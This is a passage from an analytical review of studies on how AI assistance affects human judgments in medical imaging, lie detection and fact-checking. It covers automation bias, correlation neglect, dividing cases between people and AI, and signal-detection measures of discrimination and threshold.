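These figures are AUCs, although the paper's discussion calls them accuracy. The two measures are nearly equal for this AI, because its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, but they can differ for people. The study therefore shows that assisted people separated truth from lies much less well than the accurate AI did, but not that they were right 76% of the time. The small difference between assisted people and the less accurate AI wasn't statistically significant.

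The experiment had no unaided arm, so it can't show whether the AI helped. It probably did, since earlier research cited by Loconte and colleagues finds that untrained people detect lies at about chance level. If so, the result fits the usual pattern for tasks where the AI is much stronger than people, with augmentation but no synergy. The design may also have made synergy harder than it would be with a real system. This AI's high-confidence judgments were no more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones, so participants couldn't use its confidence to decide when to trust it.

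### Finding abnormalities in fetal ultrasound

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. Thirteen American physicians looked at 750 still images, 250 of them with an abnormality, once without AI and once with it, at least 28 days apart. The AI, Sonio Suspect, looks for eight abnormalities of the brain, heart and abdomen. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

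| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| AUC | 0.689 | 0.909 |
| Time per image | 40 seconds | 23 seconds |

Sensitivity and specificity both rose, so assisted physicians did better at any base rate and any relative weighting of missed cases and false alarms, as long as sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A change in how readily they said yes couldn't by itself have raised both. Sensitivity rose for all 13 physicians, by 18 to 66 points, and specificity rose for 10 of them and fell by no more than 5 points for the other three.

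The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The researchers hadn't told the physicians which eight abnormalities the AI covered. Without AI, physicians had to notice anything that might be wrong, and any abnormality they didn't mention counted as a miss. With AI, the screen listed the AI's result for each relevant abnormality, so physicians also knew what to look for. A plain checklist might have provided part of the benefit, and a third round of readings with one would have shown how much. The physicians also saw only single images, whereas in practice they would have had a full examination with moving images.

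Morisset and colleagues suggest that the study shows synergy, because physicians corrected 30% of the AI's misses and about a quarter of its false positives. That doesn't show that they beat the AI, since they could also have rejected correct answers. The paper doesn't give the AI's own sensitivity and specificity, but it reports that the AI disagreed with the expert reference standard in 12% of cases. If those cases are the study's images, the AI alone was right about 88% of the time. The assisted physicians' accuracy also works out to about 88%, given that a third of the images were abnormal, so they would have overruled about as many of the AI's correct answers as its wrong ones.

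## Why does assistance sometimes make predictions worse?

People usually predict better with an AI's help than without it, but sometimes they do worse. They may combine its advice badly with what they already know, follow it when it is wrong, or look less carefully because the AI seems sure. Researchers have found evidence of all three, though how much they worsen predictions varies a lot.

### The ideal way to combine two opinions

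Suppose half of all cases are positive, and a radiologist and an AI each put the chance that a particular case is positive at 80%. If their evidence is independent, she should end up surer than either of them was. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

combined odds = person's odds × AI's odds / odds at the base rate

A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and a base rate of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The combined odds are therefore 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

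Independence here means that among cases with the same true answer, a high estimate from the radiologist doesn't make a high estimate from the AI more likely. This is rarely true when both estimates come from the same X-ray. If both are based on one shadow and nothing else, the AI's answer adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 80%.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out the rule for the situations in between. They treat evidence as a collection of cues and define the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the two are equally good, the person should multiply each one's log-odds by 1/(1 + λ) and add the results. When both say 80%, this gives:

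| Share of the AI's cues the person already has | Weight on each opinion | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 94% |
| Half | 2/3 | 86% |
| All | 1/2 | 80% |

If one is better than the other, the ideal weights are:

weight on person = (τ<sub>H</sub> − λτ<sub>A</sub>) / (τ<sub>H</sub> − λ²τ<sub>A</sub>)

weight on AI = τ<sub>H</sub>(1 − λ) / (τ<sub>H</sub> − λ²τ<sub>A</sub>)

Here τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> measure how informative the person's and the AI's evidence is. Someone working alone with evidence of strength τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

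People can depart from these weights by trusting the AI too little or too much, or by treating overlapping evidence as independent, which is called correlation neglect. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 67% of the time, and the person already has nine tenths of the AI's cues. With the ideal weights, she would stay at about 80%. If she adds the AI's log-odds to her own, she counts the shared cues twice and drops to 79%. Even with complete overlap, someone who starts at 80% can't lose more than about 1.4 percentage points from double counting, so in this model it does little harm to overall accuracy unless the person also overtrusts the AI.

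### Radiologists who moved towards the AI without improving

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how close professionals come to the ideal by asking 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays drawn from 324 patients at Stanford. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The study varied whether they saw an AI's probabilities and, separately, whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 that uses only the image. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the study used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the standard of truth.

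CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its scores and the radiologists' unaided estimates had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists could have gained from its advice. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not significantly reduce their average error, while seeing the patient's clinical history reduced it by 4%.

Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' own about 18% closer to them, so the radiologists weren't ignoring the AI. Their predictions improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also got worse on X-rays that the radiologists would have confidently called clear without the AI. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not do worse on average in any of these groups, because they could ignore an uninformative probability.

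To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model:

log-odds with AI = d × own log-odds + b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the AI's score should multiply the odds. Ideally, b and d would both be 1. The estimate for d was 0.88, but the estimate for b was 0.26, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 16 multiplied them by only about 2.

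Giving good advice too little weight can't make a person's decisions worse than having no advice. She adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so any change in her decision is one the ideal rule would also have made. The harm comes from the other mistake Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

Suppose 15% of X-rays show a certain finding, and an AI gives one X-ray a 30% chance of showing it. On its own, that score is evidence for the finding, because it is twice the base rate. But a radiologist who has seen a shadow on the X-ray and thinks the chance is 60% should expect a high score from an AI that analyzes the same shadow. A score of only 30% may well be a reason for her to lower her estimate, but she will raise it if she treats the score as independent of what she saw.

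Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how correlation neglect would affect them. The average error in the experiment was 0.22, measured as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the standard of truth.

| Update by someone who ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
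| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, so the radiologists' average performance stayed the same even though the AI was better than most of them. The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI than without it.

One weakness is that the study measured accuracy against specialists' opinions, and the AI may have been uncertain about the same X-rays that divided the specialists. But the pattern held in the cases where the specialists clearly leaned one way. The radiologists had also seen only 50 examples of CheXpert's output before they began, and people who had used it for months might have learned when to follow its scores.

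Kong and colleagues found a similar figure for trust in a very different setting, using data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. People gave the AI's information only 0.285 of the ideal weight, but assistance still raised their accuracy by 21 points. People assisted by GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone. In a simulation, trusting GPT-4o the right amount recovered about 2.6 points, while doing the same for Llama recovered almost nothing.

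This experiment is much better evidence of low trust than of correlation neglect. The overlap between people's cues and the AIs' was fairly small, so Kong and colleagues could estimate only roughly how well people allowed for it. In their model, low trust also partly protects people who ignore the overlap. At a trust level of 0.285, such a person becomes less accurate than she would be alone only if she already has more than about 86% of the AI's cues.

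### Missing a cancer because the AI missed it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgment, which includes taking the absence of an alarm as an all-clear. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured it in 10 readers from the UK's breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial system from Lunit. The system marked any region with a cancer suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

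The researchers had deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes in the test. It contained 14 cancers that the AI missed, 14 false alarms in healthy women, 26 cancers that the AI found and only 6 normal mammograms that it correctly left unmarked. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. The full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

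When the AI wrongly flagged healthy women's mammograms, readers recalled fewer of these women than they did without the AI, which is the opposite of automation bias. Specificity on those mammograms rose from 21% to 39%. In one example reproduced by AuntMinnie, the AI marked three regions of a normal mammogram and scored them 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on their own, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

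Both results mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round. As in the Singapore study, everyone read without AI first, so the AI may not have caused all of the change.

Eye tracking gives some evidence that readers searched less carefully. On the cancers the AI missed, they fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This 6% reduction seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half. Readers probably also looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

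The study tested one company's software, and its readers had little experience of working with AI (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). It's unclear whether more experience would help. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good AI might not notice when a software update makes it worse. In a separate study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect AI advice in about a third of cases (AuntMinnieEurope, *Women's Imaging Insider*).

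### Weighing the AI's mistakes against its successes

A drop in sensitivity from 71% to 39% is alarming, but it applies only to cancers that the AI missed. When an AI is wrong, advice from it can hardly do anything except harm, so a test made up of its mistakes will make almost any AI look bad. The overall effect also depends on how often the AI is wrong, e, and on what happens when it is right:

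overall change = (1 − e) × change when the AI is right + e × change when the AI is wrong

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide the numbers for a set of experiments on medical diagnosis, misinformation, online reviews and rearrest. Their estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the overall change was:

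0.77 × 5.5 − 0.23 × 5.3 = 3.0 points

Someone who looked only at the AI's mistakes would have concluded that advice made people 5.3 points worse.

The same calculation works for sensitivity if e is the share of cancers that the AI misses. In the test by Taib and colleagues, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. The table below shows how much readers' sensitivity would have to rise on the cancers the AI found to offset a fall on the cancers it missed, assuming that fall is 32 points in every row. The second and third rows use the AI's sensitivity at the two thresholds in the UCLA mammography study.

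| Share of cancers the AI misses | Gain needed on the cancers it finds |
|---|---|
| 35% (the test by Taib and colleagues) | 17 points |
| 26% (UCLA, stricter threshold) | 11 points |
| 6% (UCLA, looser threshold) | 2 points |

The 32-point drop probably varies between settings. Readers might rely more on an AI that rarely misses anything, and the few cancers it misses might be harder to see. But the table shows why a result from a test with many AI errors doesn't apply directly to a screening clinic.

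Real screening also has a different mixture of errors. Taib and colleagues included equal numbers of missed cancers and false alarms. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of seven studies with 447,676 examinations, gives pooled proportions of 0.12% for false negatives and 10.8% for false positives at the strictest threshold analysed, which makes false alarms about 90 times as common as missed cancers.

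Studies with a more typical mix of cases have found that AI helps. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, another eye-tracking study, found that twelve screening radiologists detected cancer more accurately overall with AI support. The Swedish screening trial also found higher sensitivity with AI. Automation bias may well have led radiologists to miss some cancers in that trial, but if so, the AI helped them find more cancers than it led them to miss.

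### Working less when the AI is sure

Checking a claim takes time, and people may skip it if an AI already seems certain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 1,501 online participants who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accuracy. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

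Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. In a second stage with 2,000 other people, showing the AI's probability reduced the time people took and their use of outside sources by about a tenth overall. Their accuracy still rose, from 68.9% without the AI to 72.3% with it.

The drop in effort did little damage overall. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used people's unaided answers to estimate how good their own evidence was at each level of effort. They calculated that the drop lowered the share of statements people could have judged correctly from their own evidence by only 0.1 percentage points, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI was confident were false. These estimates assume that time, clicks on a search link and self-reported use of sources capture all the effort that matters. They would not detect a loss of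 effort if someone spent just as long on a statement but thought less about it.

Assisted participants were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone, at 73.3%. The main reason was overconfidence. The researchers fitted a model like the one for radiologists and found that participants gave the AI's evidence 0.8 times the ideal weight and their own evidence 1.6 times. Of the statements that people in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the remaining neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1.

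The radiologists, by contrast, gave their own evidence close to the right weight but gave the AI's far too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know how good they are but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different tasks and different AIs. The right remedy could depend on which problem people have, because telling someone that the AI is reliable will help little if she already believes it but overrates her own judgment.

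Effort may matter more in other kinds of work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%, and people were more accurate overall with a less precise AI.

### Giving some cases to the AI and the rest to people

If people handle advice badly, one alternative is to let the AI decide some cases and leave the others to people. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, assisted participants were less accurate than the AI alone when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, and more accurate when it was in between. At 50%, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

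The researchers therefore designed arrangements in which the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and tested them in the second stage:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
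| AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest after seeing its probability | 74.9% |

The last two arrangements were better than either people or the AI alone, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Once the AI had decided the cases it was sure about, its advice on the rest added almost nothing, because an AI that is unsure can provide little useful information. Advice did help when people had to make every decision themselves, as they do in many courts and hospitals.

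When the AI is more accurate, giving people its advice compares less well with using the AI alone. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right on 86.4% of a sample of the same statements. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky predict that people who saw its probabilities would be right on 83.0%, and that the best division of cases between people and the AI would reach 86.7%, with people deciding about 14% of cases. They based these predictions on how people had responded to GPT-4o's probabilities, not on a new experiment. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

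The radiology experiment led to a similar recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should assess each X-ray for one finding, airspace opacity, assuming a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient. If a missed finding cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even if a miss were extremely costly, radiologists should handle only 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's output. If radiologists weighed the evidence correctly, the calculation would assign many more cases to radiologists assisted by AI.

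### Combining separate judgments by confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used an AI's confidence to decide when to rely on people. The study used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI with a search engine checked each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. Separately, 475 online workers checked the sentences without AI.

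The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. Between five and six workers checked each sentence on average, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. The AI's confidence was 62% or lower for 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' majority verdict for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3% across all sentences.

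This gain of 1.6 points is probably a slight overestimate, because Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off for being among the best on the same sentences they used to measure the result. However, a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone. The method also needs several people for each difficult sentence.

Advice could still help in this arrangement, depending on its form. When workers saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that they were right on about 85% of the sentences that the AI was unsure about. So an AI can help people on cases where its own answers are worse than theirs, as long as it shows them evidence and leaves out the verdict. As workers gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance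 that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful.

Dividing cases in this way works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose two AIs are each right on 80 cases in 100, and a person is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. The first AI is 80% confident in every case, which matches its average accuracy but doesn't show which cases to pass to the person. The second is 95% confident on 60 cases, of which it gets 57 right, and 57.5% confident on the other 40, of which it gets 23 right. If the person takes over those 40, she gets 28 right and the total rises to 85.

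If an AI tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, its confidence should help people decide when to follow its advice and when to rely on themselves. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), people made better decisions when the AI's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who compares two AIs by accuracy alone can therefore choose the less helpful one.

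### Using a second person to settle disagreements

The hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues compared with ordinary advice, hides the AI's answer from the people judging the case. One person and the AI judge it separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The outcome is the same as a majority vote between two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only for some cases. At least one person always reaches the final answer without seeing the AI's, which may matter where the law requires human judgment.

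Berger and colleagues tested the tree on 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. For every possible pair of unaided people, they worked out what the pair and the AI would have decided. The tree was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

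The advantage comes from how the two methods settle disagreements between the person and the AI. The person's first answer differed from the AI's and the AI was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, while the two differed and the AI was wrong in about 13.

| | Advised person | Second person in the tree | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | 34% | 71% | 100% |
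| Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | 80% | 47% | 0% |
| Right answers in the 34 disagreements | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, which worked well only when the AI was wrong, whereas the second person had no answer to defend. On average, though, the tree did no better than the AI would have done alone, as the last column, calculated from the same figures, shows. Its advantage over advice is therefore mainly that it gets close to the AI's accuracy while keeping people involved. In datasets where assisted people already did better than the AI, the tree increased their lead.

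The comparison somewhat favors the tree, because the tree uses two people in about a third of cases while advice uses only one. The pairs were also simulated after the fact. In a real clinic, the second person would know that a case had reached her because of a disagreement, which might change how she judged it.

Advice still does better than the tree in some conditions. The tree depends on people being reasonably good at the task without help. In a dataset of fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51.1% of the time, advice with an explanation beat the tree in three of the versions tested. The tree was also 1 to 3.3 points worse than giving the first person advice when the second person came from the least accurate third of participants. When the AI is wrong, the tree loses more than advice does. Given the average gains and losses in these datasets, advice would be better if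 the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

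## Does assistance improve discrimination or only shift the threshold?

In the example of 1,000 cases, people with AI caught 35 more positive cases and raised 60 more false alarms. This could mean that they were better at telling positive cases from negative ones (discrimination), or just that they lowered their threshold for calling a case positive, which people can be asked to do without AI. Signal detection theory, a model of how people make yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence, gives separate measures of discrimination and threshold.

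### Measuring discrimination and the criterion

The theory assumes that every case gives the person some strength of evidence for a yes. In *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, for instance, the evidence is a doctor's sense of how much a patient needs a cancer referral. Positive cases give stronger evidence on average, but some negative cases give stronger evidence than some positive ones. The person says yes when the evidence is above their threshold.

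Suppose the evidence from positive cases and from negative cases follows two bell curves of the same width. One TPR and one FPR are then enough to work out how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies:

d' = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −0.5 × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

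Discrimination, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and is 0 for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. When c is 0, the FNR and the FPR are equal. A higher c means the person demands more evidence before saying yes.

| | TPR | FPR | z(TPR) | z(FPR) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
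| Unaided people | 55% | 10% | 0.13 | −1.28 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Assisted people | 72.5% | 17.5% | 0.60 | −0.93 | 1.53 | 0.17 |

Discrimination rose only a little, while the threshold fell a lot. With a d' of 1.41, the unaided people would have caught about 136 positive cases if they had lowered their threshold until they raised 140 false alarms, as the assisted people did. The assisted people caught 145. So the lower threshold accounts for about 26 of their 35 extra catches, and better discrimination accounts for about 9.

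Researchers often call a change in c a bias, but it can be an improvement. With a cost ratio of β, the best criterion under the same assumptions is:

best c = ln[(1 − base rate) / (β × base rate)] / d'

At the example's base rate of 20%, the best criterion is 0 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and assistance moved people closer to it. If the two errors are equally bad, the best criterion is between 0.9 and 1, and assistance moved people further from it.

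### What if the curves have different widths?

Some positive cases are obvious and others are nearly invisible, so their curve may well be wider than the one for negative cases. In that case, d' can change when only the threshold moves. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 airport security officers looked for prohibited items in 128 X-ray images of bags, sometimes with an instruction to say yes more readily. The instruction shouldn't have affected their ability to see the items, yet d' fell when they followed it.

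In a second experiment, 124 officers also rated their confidence, which let the researchers estimate the widths. The curve for harmless bags was about half as wide as the curve for bags with a prohibited item. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure alongside d' for tasks like this:

d<sub>a</sub> = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(TPR) − s × z(FPR)]

Here s is the width of the negative curve divided by the width of the positive one. If s is 1, d<sub>a</sub> equals d'.

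If s is 0.5, assistance raises discrimination in the 1,000-case example from 0.97 to 1.35, a much larger gain than the gain in d'. Unaided people who lowered their threshold until they raised 140 false alarms would have caught only about 124 positive cases, so better discrimination would account for about 21 of the 35 extra catches instead of 9. The conclusion that assistance mostly shifted the threshold therefore depends on an assumption that can't be tested with a single TPR and FPR.

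When s is below 1, d' understates discrimination for people who have become readier to flag and overstates it for people who have become stricter. Researchers can estimate s from confidence ratings or compare the arms at matched error rates, as the next section explains.

### Recommendations that changed the errors but not the accuracy

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured d' and c in an online experiment with 290 people in the UK. In each trial, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some of the words were misleading and could make people see a theme that wasn't there. One group worked alone, and the others had help from a simulated AI, which was built from GPT-4's answers and set to be right 70% of the time.

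| What people saw | Difference in c from the group without AI |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but the AI's recommendations led people to accept weaker evidence. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this effect. People who saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation also lowered their criterion between the 10 practice trials and the 10 test trials, while people without AI did not.

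Benk and Miller argue that designers should protect people's own standards of evidence. That makes sense if those standards are right, but the participants' standards started out very strict, with a criterion (c) of about 1.16. Someone with that criterion and a d' of 1 would catch only about a quarter of positive cases. A push towards saying yes might have helped, depending on how harmful a miss would be.

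Ten answers per person also give only a rough estimate of d', so the experiment could have missed a modest change in discrimination. The paper's claim that experts are as susceptible as novices has even less support, because the participants were all lay people. Those who knew more about the task had better discrimination than those who knew less, but a similar criterion. That doesn't show that the AI shifted both groups' criteria equally.

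### Withholding the AI's doubtful answers

If recommendations affect people's thresholds, one might hide the ones likely to be wrong. Researchers often simulate this by assuming that people who get no advice on a case decide as they would without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

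The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For each cause, they decided whether to give the standard treatment. They handled three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw some predictions replaced by a message that the AI deferred to them. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

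The table covers only the predictions chosen for withholding. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.

| | Accuracy | FNR | FPR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Clinicians who saw the predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Clinicians told that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% | 0.43 | 0.01 |

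Seeing the wrong predictions almost eliminated the clinicians' discrimination and barely changed their criterion. Withholding the predictions returned false positives to the usual level but did not reduce misses. Patients who needed treatment were therefore less likely to get it than without AI, and Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the worse error in this condition.

The clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or they may have focused on the causes for which the AI did give a prediction. Misses rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had, but the latter group was also older and included more physicians.

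The estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the unaided FPR runs from 18% to 67%), so the values of d' and c are only a rough guide. In real use, it also wouldn't be known which of the AI's predictions were wrong. But the increase in misses was statistically significant, which is a good reason to doubt simulations that assume people perform the same when the AI withholds a prediction as they do without the AI.

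### Strokes, blocked bowels and broken elbows

Reader studies show both improved discrimination and a shifted threshold, in proportions that vary by study. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026) asked five readers to look for strokes in 250 MRI scans, most of them chosen because the stroke was small or very recent. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked three readers to check abdominal X-rays of 158 young children for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next.

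| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke: unaided | 74.6% | 88.8% | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| Stroke: assisted | 90.6% | 84.0% | 2.31 | −0.16 |
| Stroke: AI alone | 94.1% | 50.0% | 1.56 | −0.78 |
| Intussusception: unaided | 49.7% | 77.1% | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Intussusception: assisted | 47.6% | 93.0% | 1.42 | 0.77 |
| Intussusception: AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% | 1.81 | 0.00 |

With AI, the stroke readers became better at recognising strokes and also more willing to report one. Unaided, their z-scores were 0.66 for the hit rate (74.6%) and −1.22 for the false-alarm rate (11.2%). The difference gives a d', which measures discrimination, of 1.88. Half the sum with the sign reversed gives a c, which measures the threshold, of 0.28. With AI, the z-scores were 1.32 and −0.99, so d' rose to 2.31 and c fell to −0.16.

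By this measure, the stroke AI performed worse than the unaided readers, and it marked a lesion in half of the scans that had none. It could still help readers because it detected strokes that people missed. Among the 3,986 patients from whom the researchers drew the test scans, the hospital's original reports had missed 54 strokes, and the AI found 43 of them.

The effect of AI differed greatly between readers, which the averages don't show. A first-year radiology resident detected 88.2% of strokes with AI, up from 71.2% without it, but specificity fell from 96.3% to 88.8%. The resident's d' barely changed, from 2.34 to 2.40, so nearly all the change was a shift in threshold. The neuroradiologist's sensitivity rose from 62.9% to 94.7% with little loss of specificity, and d' rose from 1.86 to 2.97.

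The study included only 80 stroke-free scans, so the overall fall in specificity was about four scans per reader. Four of the five readers were residents, none of the five had the patients' clinical information, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI. The hospital's original reports on the same scans had a sensitivity of 80.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, which gives a d' of 2.71. The assisted readers had higher sensitivity but lower discrimination, so the study doesn't show that the AI would improve on the hospital's normal practice.

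In the intussusception study, readers' sensitivity stayed about the same with AI and they raised far fewer false alarms, so both d' and c went up. But most of the drop in false alarms came from a first-year resident, who wrongly flagged 45% of the healthy children without AI and 7% with it. The other two readers' specificity rose by about 5 points each, which wasn't statistically significant. All three read without AI first and with it six months later, so the resident may have gained experience in between. Even with AI, the readers missed half of the cases, while the AI alone missed fewer than a fifth.

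In some studies, AI assistance changed almost only discrimination or almost only the threshold. In the Singapore mammography study, Goh and colleagues found that AI raised junior residents' sensitivity from 56.9% to 61.6% and their specificity from 94.6% to 96.3%. Their discrimination (d') rose from 1.78 to 2.08, and their threshold (criterion) stayed almost the same.

*Elbow trauma in children* tested two AI models with eight radiologists. The first model raised sensitivity from 82% to 88% and left specificity at 89%. The second raised sensitivity from 83% to 85% but lowered specificity from 86% to 83%. Discrimination (d') stayed at about 2.0 with the second model, so it seems only to have made the radiologists more willing to report an injury.

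### How the AI's tuning affects people

People might answer yes more often when an AI assistant often recommends yes. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online project in which members of the public watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. Each volunteer judged 40 videos alone and later another 40 with a simulated assistant. The assistants were all right 75% of the time but made different errors.

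| Assistant's TPR and FPR | People's TPR | People's FPR | People's d' | People's c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 57% → 66% | 25% → 21% | 0.85 → 1.22 | 0.25 → 0.20 |
| 95% and 45% | 59% → 72% | 23% → 19% | 0.97 → 1.46 | 0.26 → 0.15 |
| 55% and 5% | 56% → 60% | 25% → 16% | 0.83 → 1.25 | 0.26 → 0.37 |

Discrimination improved with all three assistants. People's criterion (c) shifted only slightly toward their assistant's. The assistant that often labeled vessels "stalled" had a c of −0.76 and lowered people's c by about 0.1, and the strictest assistant, at +0.76, raised it by about the same amount. The volunteers probably weren't adjusting deliberately, because 62% of them thought their assistant made equal numbers of errors on flowing and stalled vessels, whichever assistant they had.

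Volunteers of middling ability gained most from the assistant that often labelled vessels "stalled", going from 70% to 80% accuracy. Inkpen and colleagues explain that these people were already good at recognising flowing vessels, so they could reject the assistant's false alarms and benefit from the stalls it found. However, each group had only about 20 people. Although the three assistants were equally accurate, the balanced one had a d' of 1.35 and the other two had 1.77, so those two may have helped more because they were better at telling stalled vessels from flowing ones.

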